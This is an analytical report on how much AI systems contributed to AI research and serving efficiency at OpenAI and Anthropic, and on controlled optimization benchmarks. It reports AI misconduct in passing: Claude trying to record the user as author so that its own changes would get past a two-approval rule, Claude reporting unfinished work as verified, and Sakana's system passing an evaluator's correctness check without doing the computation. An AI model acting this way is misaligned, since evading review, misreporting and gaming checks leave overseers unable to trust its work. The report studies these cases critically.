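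People contributed more to the kernels than the description of Sol's work suggests. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write kernels in Triton, the language Meta's agent uses, and the related language Gluon, both of which OpenAI maintains. It also invested in tools for checking Sol's kernels, including one called FpSan. Checking is difficult because a rewritten kernel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so engineers can't simply require its output to match the original's digit for digit.

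The third figure concerns *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, stopping at the first mistake and supplying the right token itself. The average number of tokens per pass is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

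If the probability rises to 87%, the average becomes about 3.9, a gain of 15%. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%, but doesn't define this efficiency or describe the earlier draft model.

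The draft model is a good target for automation because the large model checks every guess it makes. In the standard method, a poor draft model slows answers down but doesn't make them worse, so an evaluator can focus on measuring speed, as it could with Google's tiling rule.

Sol's last task was to choose settings such as the batch size and the way OpenAI divides a model among chips. Engineers had relied on broad rules because there were too many combinations to test systematically. With Sol, they now generate and test settings for each type of workload. OpenAI gives no figure for the result.

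Together, the two gains probably cut serving costs by less than 30%. They would have cut costs by about 30% (1 − 0.80/1.15) if the 15% gain applied to all serving and didn't overlap with the 20% saving. But a draft model speeds up only the writing of answers, and reading prompts also costs money.

No outsider has published a check of these figures. Ojstersek repeats the 20% and the 15%, but OpenAI's team supplied them to him in writing. His interviews help show what engineers could have achieved without AI, because they include large gains that he doesn't credit to any AI system. OpenAI's engineers stopped resending the whole conversation with every request, which made agents' tasks roughly 40% faster from start to finish. They also found that many servers had outdated processors, and switching to newer ones improved the time to the first token by 20%. These gains are in other parts of the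 system, but they suggest that a fast-growing company had plenty of room for improvement, and that its engineers might have found a gain of 15% or 20% without AI.

### Who found the problem and who fixed it

OpenAI gives Sol more credit for some changes than for others. It writes that Sol "helps us analyze" traffic, so Sol assists engineers who are studying the problem themselves. It writes that Sol "autonomously rewrote" the kernels, meaning Sol wrote the code without a person directing each step. For the workload settings, OpenAI writes that "we were able to" analyze and optimize, so the engineers do the work, using Sol as a tool.

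| Change | Reported gain | Who found the problem | Who produced the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting requests (April) | Over 20% faster token generation | Unclear; Codex analyzed the traffic | Codex |
| Load balancing (July) | No figure | Engineers and Sol together | Engineers and Sol together |
| Forward pass and kernels (July) | 20% lower serving costs | Sol, within a part that engineers had chosen | Sol |
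| Draft model (July) | Over 15% better token-generation efficiency | Unclear | Sol |
| Workload settings (July) | No figure | Engineers | Engineers, using Sol |

OpenAI doesn't report who decided to deploy any of these changes. It describes Sol as "landing several of these gains autonomously". To programmers, landing a change usually means merging it into the shared code, so Sol may have merged its own work, but OpenAI may also be using "landing" loosely to mean getting results. Even if Sol merged the code, engineers may have reviewed it first or set the tests it had to pass. "Autonomously" could describe any of these arrangements, which differ a great deal in how much control people kept.

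OpenAI's own accounts also differ in how much they credit Sol. In September, Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that Sol "helped improve" the serving software, and gave the same 20% figure. She attributed the 15% only to "additional improvements", without mentioning Sol. A summary for customers naturally leaves out detail, but someone who read only this one would give Sol less credit.

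The April heuristics, the kernels and the draft model all count as attributable wins. The evidence for the size of the gains is weaker than for Google's tiling rule, because Google at least described how it timed the kernel. Load balancing and the workload settings may have saved as much or more, but they don't count as attributable wins because there are no figures for them.

### Later models and OpenAI's own chip

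OpenAI's claims for its GPT-6 models are harder to interpret. Harris (2026) writes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on the chip supplier's blog, that GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to eight times as fast as its Standard mode. In the same post, Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, says the company used its internal models to optimize serving for this mode. Neither he nor Harris separates the models' contribution from that of the engineers or the hardware.

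The eightfold speedup is also a comparison between two modes sold at the same time, not between the software before and after the AI's changes. A company can speed up each answer by putting fewer requests in a batch, which makes every token more expensive. For example, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for a GPT-5.5 mode that was 1.5 times as fast. So the speedup doesn't mean that OpenAI's chips produce eight times as much text.

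Lower prices aren't evidence that AI tuned the serving systems either. *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra uses 22% fewer tokens and costs developers 20% less. A model can use fewer tokens because it was trained to reach answers more directly, and a company can cut prices to win customers.

OpenAI gives a more specific result for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom for serving models. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code on selected parts of GPT-OSS, a model whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI states that the speedup doesn't apply to the full model. Beating experts' code is a better test than beating a fixed number of chunks, but the chip was new, so the experts had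 had little time to tune their code for it.

Using Codex with Astra, the team also got three models that weren't in the chip's original plan running at high performance within two months. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long engineers would have needed without that help. As of August, OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026, so these laboratory results had not yet produced savings in production.

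### What cheaper serving does for research

Cheaper serving can help research directly because researchers also use models to generate a great deal of text. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes the same forward passes as answering a customer. Researchers also generate text when they test models or use agents for their own work. Friar reports that in August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

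Some improvements carry over to research more easily than others. A faster kernel works for any text the model produces, as long as the batches are similar in size and shape. Routing rules tuned to customers' traffic may not suit reinforcement learning, where thousands of attempts start at once. A draft model learns to predict the output of one large model. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the large model, so the draft model's guesses get worse unless it is retrained.

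The other possible benefit comes from chips no longer needed to serve customers. Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips for customers and 50,000 for research, and better software cuts the computing needed for each token by 20%. Serving the same customers now takes 40,000 chips. If researchers spend half their computing on generating text, that part falls from 25,000 chips to 20,000, so the same research needs only 45,000 chips in total.

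If researchers keep their 50,000 chips, they can do 50/45 = 1.11 times as much work. If they also get the 10,000 chips freed from serving customers, they can do 60/45 = 1.33 times as much. In general, when researchers spend a share *g* of their computing on generating text and keep the same chips, their work grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2*g*). All the shares here are assumptions, not figures from OpenAI:

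| Share of research computing spent generating text | Extra research if customers get the freed chips | Extra research if researchers get the freed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 19% | 43% |

In this example, the gain to research depends more on who gets the freed chips than on how much text the researchers generate. If generating text takes only 10% of research computing, nearly all of a possible 22% gain depends on managers moving chips from customers to research. Harris points out that companies can reuse Nvidia's chips for training, serving and reinforcement learning, so managers can move those quite easily. Jalapeño is built for serving, so it would help research mainly by generating text or by freeing other chips.

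OpenAI's statements suggest that customers get much of the benefit. In July, OpenAI wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity and that its serving work mainly aimed to produce more tokens with the same hardware. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) cites the *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption because more uses become worthwhile. In the example above, if customers asked for 25% more text, serving them would take all 10,000 freed chips. If they asked for more, the company would have to buy chips or take some from research.

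Research can still benefit through revenue. When it announced Jalapeño in June, OpenAI (2026) described a cycle in which efficient computing leads to better models, more customers and more money for infrastructure. This could eventually help researchers more than a few thousand freed chips would. But it works through sales and investment over months or years, and OpenAI would find it very hard to measure how much a kernel that Sol rewrote contributed to a later model's progress.

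## Claimed discoveries by Claude that shrank when Anthropic checked them

Anthropic employees began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and in the first weeks several claims circulated that the model had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic followed up on each claim and reported on April 7, in section 2.3.6 of the model's system card, that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. OpenAI has also described what its models contributed, but it hasn't reported going back later to check how much credit they deserved.

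### What Anthropic published about the check

In its one-paragraph account, Anthropic doesn't give the number of claims, describe any of the contributions, or explain who checked them and with what records. Readers can't tell whether a typical claim shrank by a tenth or by nine tenths.

The paragraph is also part of Anthropic's argument that AI was not speeding up its research enough to cross the threshold in its safety policy. The company had to decide this shortly after its models' benchmark scores rose faster than their earlier trend. Small AI contributions support its conclusion, so Anthropic had a reason to give its AI less credit, whereas a company announcing an improvement usually benefits from giving more. Without the cases, outsiders cannot tell whether this incentive affected the check.

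Some of the claims would probably have shrunk even if people had made the discoveries. Anthropic notes that it becomes more confident about the size of a contribution over time. For example, a method that saves 5% of the computing in small experiments may save only 1% in a large training run. To learn whether employees overrate AI discoveries in particular, Anthropic would have to check claims about human discoveries from the same weeks and see whether they shrank as much.

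Other evidence suggests that employees initially overestimate a model. Anthropic asked 18 of them about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't talk through the answers with the employees, but it suspects the numbers would have fallen if it had, because that happened with its previous model.

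### Carrying out someone else's plan

Anthropic writes that some apparent discoveries turned out to be "reliable execution of a human-specified approach". It gives no example, so here is an invented one.

A researcher suspects that a company trains its models on too much text that teaches them nothing. She writes a short plan to score each document by how much a small model learns from it, remove the lowest-scoring 30%, and train again. On Friday she gives the plan to an AI model. By Monday it has written the code, run 40 experiments, and reported that removing 20% works best and cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance by 6%. A colleague announces that the AI has discovered a way to save 6%.

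Someone then reads the plan and finds that the researcher came up with the idea and the scoring method. She had proposed removing 30%, which would have saved 4%. The AI chose a better setting, which added two percentage points to the saving, and she might have found that setting herself with a few more experiments.

The AI also did the work, which may matter more than the two points. If the researcher would otherwise have been too busy to try her plan for three months, the full 6% during those months is due to the AI, even though the idea was hers.

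It can be hard to decide when a person has specified the approach. "Make training cheaper" leaves nearly everything to the AI, while "remove the lowest-scoring 30%" leaves very little. Anthropic doesn't publish the criterion it used. Google's tiling rule for Gemini would probably count as the AI's own approach under most criteria, because people chose the kernel and built the test but AlphaEvolve wrote the rule.

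In Anthropic's later descriptions of typical research sessions, Claude does a good deal of the execution. The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a researcher who was studying a new way to steer a model's behavior from the inside. The researcher brought the question, and Claude did a lot of useful work on it. Claude read the existing code, answered conceptual questions, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results.

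### Credit that blurs over time

In other cases the credit "blurred once the full timeline was accounted for". Again Anthropic gives no example. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's training runs lose a little progress every time they restart after a hardware failure:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 12 | Engineer A writes in a chat that restarts may be resetting part of the training software. |
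| January 20 | An older AI model writes a test for her, which confirms a small loss. |
| February 10 | Engineer B writes a fix, but it crashes because of an unrelated bug. He plans to return to it on March 31. |
| March 3 | A new AI model, asked why restarts lose progress, finds B's abandoned code, repairs the bug and gets the fix working. |

The fix saves 1.5% of training time. A diagnosed the problem, an older model helped confirm the diagnosis, and B wrote most of the solution. Someone who knew only about March 3 would credit the new model with both the diagnosis and the solution. If B would otherwise have kept to his plan and found the bug quickly, the new model only delivered the 1.5% saving four weeks earlier.

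There is no single correct way to divide the credit. The company needed A, B and the new model to have the fix on March 3. If each gets full credit for the fix, the total is three times the actual gain. A company that adds up its AI's contributions this way can credit the AI with far more progress than the company has made.

Checking a timeline depends on records, which AI models can make less reliable. The Mythos 5 card describes a session in which Claude was helping to merge a code change. Changes written by an AI agent needed two approvals, while changes written by a person needed only one. Claude had earlier saved a note telling itself always to record the user as the author, and it tried to follow the note until a permission check blocked it. Anthropic published this as an example of unsafe behavior, but a successful attempt would also leave a record crediting a person with the AI's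 work.

Claude's own reports can also overstate its work. In a sample of 886 uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 16 cases in which Claude reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Mythos Preview once told a user that a training run had reached 100% of its target because it mistook the target figure for the progress so far. An employee who trusted such a report could pass on an exaggerated claim, although Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the claims it followed up began this way.

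### Contributions that nobody claimed

Anthropic concedes that its "focus on positive claims provides some selection bias". It checked whether Mythos Preview deserved the credit people had given it, but doesn't report looking for contributions that nobody had credited to the model. A check like this can find exaggerated contributions but will miss any that people overlooked.

Checking only the improvements credited to AI can make an estimate of its contribution worse. Suppose ten improvements each save 1% of a company's computing, and AI is responsible for 0.4 percentage points of each, or 4 points in total. Employees credit the AI with all of the saving from four improvements and none from the other six, so their total is also 4 points. The company then checks the four claims and correctly cuts each to 0.4 points, which lowers the total to 1.6 points, less than half the true figure.

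Overlooked contributions are probably common, because much of what a model does for a researcher wouldn't seem like a discovery to anyone. It may find a bug before it ruins an experiment, or rule out bad ideas so that the researcher can spend her time on a good one. It may suggest something in conversation that she later remembers as her own idea. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. When a review prevents a failure, nothing happens that anyone could trace back to the model.

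Anthropic could reduce the bias by choosing research projects at random and reconstructing how each one happened, whether or not anyone had praised the AI. The Mythos 5 card comes closer to this, because it draws on ordinary sessions. But for its examples of typical use, Anthropic had an automated grader score the value of each session and picked sessions near the median. Any session with a major discovery would have scored far above the median and been left out.

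### Crediting the jump in Mythos Preview to people

In the same section of the April card, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's combined score on many benchmarks was above the trend set by earlier models, and attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details of the research are sensitive.

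Interviews are fairly good at showing who had an idea, because researchers usually remember where an important one came from, especially if it noticeably improved their company's best model. The models they had at the time were also weaker than Mythos Preview. If an older Claude model had proposed the central advance, someone would probably have said so.

They are much worse at showing how long the work would have taken without AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the share for the months in which its researchers made these advances, but it was probably well above a few percent, so many of them presumably had help with code. Whether the help was "significant" depends on what the interviewer meant and what each person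 took for granted. A researcher who got her results in three weeks instead of five because of AI could honestly answer that it had given no significant aid to the advance.

Anthropic also seems to have checked claims that credited the AI more closely than claims that credited people. When employees credited the AI, Anthropic looked at the full timeline and found that people had contributed more than it first seemed. For the discoveries it credited to people, it reports only that it asked them. A similar search through old chats, code and AI sessions might have shown that some of these discoveries were partly the work of a model. Anthropic may have done such a search, but it doesn't mention one.

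The attribution covers only "the gains we can identify", and Anthropic doesn't report how much of the jump those gains explain. The interviews are quite strong evidence that no AI system had the main ideas if those gains explain nearly all of it. If they explain half, the rest could have come from more computing, better data, AI help or many small changes.

Anthropic could test the attribution more directly by adapting CoBench, an internal test described in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and the model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic could give the older models each research project behind Mythos Preview as it stood just before the advance. Repeated failure would be good evidence that those models could not have supplied the key idea, although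 it would not show how much time they had saved by writing code.

According to the April card, an outside group ran a roughly similar test on a different problem. The group took a machine learning task whose solution was unpublished and asked models to rediscover the five insights behind it. Mythos Preview found four, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the four. The task had a clear measure of success and fast feedback, which suits AI unusually well, but the result still makes it harder to assume that earlier models had no research ideas to offer.

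### What outside reviewers saw

Anthropic writes that it gave external reviewers more detail about the advances, and refers readers to the card's section on external testing. That section covers tests of Mythos Preview's capabilities by the research groups METR and Epoch AI and by other, unnamed partners. It doesn't identify which reviewers received the extra detail or include any reviewer's opinion on whether people or AI deserve the credit for the gains, so readers have only Anthropic's word for the conclusion.

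METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen related evidence about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable in February. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version, some results of its internal monitoring, the questions in a staff survey, and details of its follow-up with participants. So Anthropic can show sensitive evidence to outsiders who then publish their opinion. But the review doesn't settle how much credit Mythos Preview deserves, because it covers only the February report.

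METR's later statements are also inconclusive. In a passage that Anthropic quotes in the June card, METR judged that Mythos 5 was unlikely to be capable of fully automating research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident. In September, METR suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity, but Anthropic quotes METR as saying it had not tried to assess the company's methods for such estimates.

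### Why a model's effect on research appears later

Any AI help with the jump must have come from models earlier than Mythos Preview, just as Gemini models sped up the training of their successors. Anthropic makes this point in the April card and adds that it had not yet observed what Mythos Preview contributed to its successors.

The delay can be long. Suppose researchers get a new model in early March and it helps them find a better training method within a month. They spend six weeks testing the method at small and medium scale, three months on a large training run, and another month on further training and safety tests. The method appears in a finished model in mid-September, more than six months after the earlier model arrived. Improvements to later stages of training can reach users sooner, and so can faster kernels, which engineers can install partway through a run.

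The delay affects how to read Anthropic's evidence from later models. In June, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a cycle of compounding gains, Mythos 5 should have risen even further above the old trend, which it did not. But Mythos 5 came out only 15 weeks after employees first got Mythos Preview. Anthropic hasn't published when it began training Mythos 5, and it may have settled much of the design before Mythos Preview could help. Mythos 5.1 is a better test because it came out on September 1, about 27 weeks after employees first got Mythos Preview, and its score showed no sign of further acceleration. But Anthropic warned that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration.

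A company that waits to see faster progress in its finished models will notice AI's help late. By the time an improved model exists, researchers may already have replaced the AI system that helped build it with a stronger one.

### Later claims, without a published check

Anthropic has since credited Claude with several specific achievements. In one case it describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little guidance. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. The credit is fairly clear, because Claude worked out the method itself and engineers would have taken longer. But Claude's fix restored the system to working order without improving how models are trained.

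In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes can be credited to Claude, but if nobody would have done the work otherwise, as Anthropic says, Claude didn't save four years of labor. The fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable, which may do little to speed up AI research.

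The strongest claim is about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored solutions on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

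The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in production. The work is good evidence that Claude can do research when people supply a reliable score, but it isn't an attributable win because Anthropic doesn't report using the method.

None of these accounts describes a follow-up like the one in April. According to the June card, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 with the same methods as Mythos Preview, but the card doesn't list claimed discoveries or report what became of them. Neither does the July card for Claude Opus 5 or the September card for Mythos 5.1. In all three, Anthropic relies on benchmark trends, internal measures it mostly keeps private, and its experience using the models. In the July card, for example, Anthropic reasons that if Opus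 5 were much better at AI research than Mythos 5, more employees would have started using it.

Employees may have made no major claims about these models, or Anthropic may have checked the claims without publishing the results. The question became more important in August, when Anthropic said it was seeing signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic removed many of its measures of that acceleration from the public version of its August risk report. If it published a few discoveries with their full timelines, even old ones that are no longer sensitive, outsiders could judge for themselves how much of the work Claude did.

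## What controlled optimization tests show

When a company reports that AI sped up its software, readers usually have to guess how good the old code was and how much the engineers helped. In a controlled test, the testers choose the starting code, leave the AI to work alone and can give several models the same task. The speedup depends heavily on the starting code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup in one test, while the newer Opus 4.8 achieved only 1.5% in another.

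### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives its models working code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code faster. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and later that year Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast. In 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 34 times and Mythos Preview reached 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

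Speedups this large are possible only because the starting code was slow. Unless Mythos Preview changed the calculation, a 52-fold speedup means the original program used less than 2% of what the hardware could do. A slow program might process examples one at a time instead of in batches, store numbers more precisely than it needs to, and leave most of the processor's cores idle. The speedups from separate fixes multiply, so four routine fixes that each make the whole program 2.7 times as fast together make it 53 times as fast.

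If the original code took 100 minutes to run, the four models' versions would take about 33, 6, 2.9 and 1.9 minutes. Mythos Preview's version would therefore be only about one minute faster than Opus 4.6's. But that is a cut of about a third, made after the easiest fixes were gone, so it may have taken more skill than the earlier steps.

Mythos Preview's result also doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person, because the person in Anthropic's estimate works for a day at most. If every further quadrupling took another four to eight hours, that person would reach a 52-fold speedup in 11 to 23 hours, and probably longer, since each fix leaves fewer easy ones. The test is good evidence that the model can do days of an engineer's work by itself, but weak evidence that it can find improvements that experts have missed.

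### The NanoGPT speedrun

In July, METR (2026) published a test that started from code people had been improving for almost two years. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 85.56 seconds in March 2026 (record 78). In an April note, METR (2026) had written that such contests are appealing because the task resembles real AI research and the history of records gives a rough idea of how much human work each gain took.

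Six models each started from record 78 and worked alone for up to five days. Each could spend up to $10,000 and use 32 H100s to run experiments in parallel. METR's software pushed them to keep going, because agents often stop before they have tried very hard.

METR had first tried a starting point from November 2024 and discarded the results. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which it had evidently learned about in training. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of them knew of any.

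Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly the gain from one or two human contributions. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final code again. Record 78 already included some changes written by AI, so the models had fewer easy improvements left to find than in code written only by people.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two successful models' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which the model devised after measuring where each training step lost time. He rejected changes that worked only at the exact accuracy the contest requires, such as freezing part of the network just before training ends. Most of the rest was what he called "fiddling with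 knobs" and was less useful for training other models.

### What the same money buys from people

METR also estimated what a person would have achieved on the same budget. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR then had a language model estimate from the submitted code how many hours every record took, and raised the results by 58% because its estimates for the six records were too low. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which METR rounded to $2,500.

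An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same speedup. Below that budget, the agent achieves a larger speedup than a person would. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, and METR would expect a person to achieve a 1.3% speedup with that amount. With $10,000, a person would achieve about 4%, while Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and the two models that found nothing had horizons of zero.

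A company would gain little by running the agent a second time. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. The first picks nearly all the fruit within reach, so a second of the same height finds little left to pick, while people can still reach the higher fruit.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
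|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its estimate is probably too low, partly because it leaves out the research papers that contestants drew on. It also leaves out time spent thinking. One contestant, who set 18 records, estimated that he spent about 500 hours on background thinking and conversations. If his direct work took 24 hours per record, the average in the interviews, it would come to 432 hours, so including those 500 hours would more than double the total time behind his gains.

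METR expects that a better setup would reduce the agents' costs without raising their final speedups much. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR suspects that many were wasteful. One of the two contestants said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

The study also compares people working without AI to AI working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls this perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because researchers usually work with AI. A contestant who picks the ideas and has an agent test them might do better than either would alone, but METR has not measured this on the speedrun.

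### How much room was left

By October 2026, the record had fallen from 85.56 seconds to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the steps. After a series of small gains, one record cut the time by 41%, from 67.56 seconds to 39.9, by combining several changes. Brunborg then cut the remaining time by 83%. He used the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which words tend to follow a given phrase in the training data, and gave the model the most likely words as hints.

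The code METR started from could therefore be made almost 13 times as fast within the contest's rules, even though people had already worked on it for a long time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found only small adjustments to the existing method, while a new idea could have produced much larger gains. Brunborg's table may help large models less, because they memorize rare passages better than small ones do.

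These jumps also make METR's $2,500 figure less reliable, because it depends on progress being fairly steady, as it was in METR's data, where no recent record had saved more than 8%. If one contestant's idea can save 83%, an average over the small gains understates how productive human effort is. AI may have helped with these later records too, in which case people don't deserve all the credit.

### Newer models on the speedrun

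METR's study left out several models that were already available or about to appear, including Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, covers all three. It reports 153 runs by 18 models on a separate track of the contest, where the goal is to improve the *optimizer*, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

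The models didn't have equal time, however. Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and GPT-5.5's lasted 1.1 days. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 about 16%, based on Prime Intellect's scores. The software around the model also seems to matter, since Kimi K3 closed 52% with one agent program and 46% with another. Catching up with a published record is also an easier test than METR's, because a model may remember from its training how people set the record.

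In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", a version of the contest with tighter constraints. The test was a small part of METR's assessment, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic said METR's findings were consistent with its own view that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends.

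METR (2026) gave the speedrun more weight when assessing the next model, Mythos 5.2. It judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", primarily because of its strong performance on the budget speedrun and the information Anthropic had shared. Verifiable tasks have a reliable way to check the answer, so the judgment doesn't extend to research in which people disagree about what counts as a good result.

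A high score on the speedrun may also reflect practice. METR pointed out in its July study that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed whether it trains models on the speedrun. A model that had practiced on it would quickly find good changes there without being equally good at improving a company's private training code. METR suggests measuring expenditure horizons on several hard problems, so that the results depend less on practice with any one of them. This difficulty may be growing, since METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

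### KernelShift

Anthropic's test and METR's may have produced different results partly because one used a private exercise and the other a public contest. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It gives AI agents the same job, speeding up a kernel for processors designed by Arm, and measures the results against code that ranges from lightly to very heavily tuned.

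The main experiment covers 79 kernels from four sources. Two of the sources are general libraries: ncnn, which runs neural networks on phones, and llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. SIMD Loops is a set of short routines that Arm's programmers wrote by hand, and KleidiAI contains Arm's specialist kernels for AI. The agents start from plain, slow code and can compile, test or inspect their programs 40 times in total.

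| Source | Speed of the best AI system's kernels compared with the source's own | Share of the chip's theoretical limit that the source's own kernels reach |
|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 2.74 times | 7% |
| llama.cpp | 1.95 times | 8% |
| SIMD Loops | 1.56 times | 37% |
| KleidiAI | 0.70 times | 43% |

The closer the human code is to the chip's limit, the worse the agents do against it, and this also holds for individual kernels. In llama.cpp, the existing code for one simple operation, RMSNorm, is only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' code is typically 6 times as fast as the existing code. For some compressed matrix multiplications, the existing code is 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' code runs at only 0.57 to 0.69 times its speed.

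On the KleidiAI kernels, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, made the starting code 19.8 times as fast. Arm's engineers had written kernels 28.2 times as fast as the same starting code. A company could therefore report the first figure as a large AI speedup even though its code would run 30% slower than Arm's free library.

The figure of 0.70 is uncertain because it covers only six kernels. Claude Code won on two and lost on four, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.98. The agents also had a small budget, and in a separate experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6's kernels were about a quarter faster after 100 steps than after 40. Two of the seven researchers work for Arm, which helped fund the study.

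AI models can also struggle with new hardware. Arm's SME2 instructions multiply matrices in a way that requires programmers to restructure their code. On 20 kernels, GPT-5.6 Luna's code reached 0.14 times the speed of code by Arm's experts when it could use only older instructions, but 0.085 times when SME2 was available, because it spent attempts on code that failed or ran slowly. Giving it Arm's documentation made its code faster, but mostly by steering it back to the older instructions. Opus 4.8 did much better. On one kernel, it learned how the instructions worked through several failed attempts, then reached 0.94 times the speed of the experts' code.

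Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of faster kernels on a whole program's speed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 18 matrix-multiplication kernels for two language models, and on average they ran about 1.5 times as fast as llama.cpp's. With these kernels installed, the models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.57 times as fast but generated answers only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast, because generating answers depends more on memory and on operations Claude hadn't changed. Each kernel handles only one matrix shape, whereas llama.cpp's code has to work for any model.

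### False speedups

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written GPU kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Programmers who reran the published kernels soon found that one was three times slower. The system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the computation. Sakana acknowledged the problem and withdrew its speedup claims.

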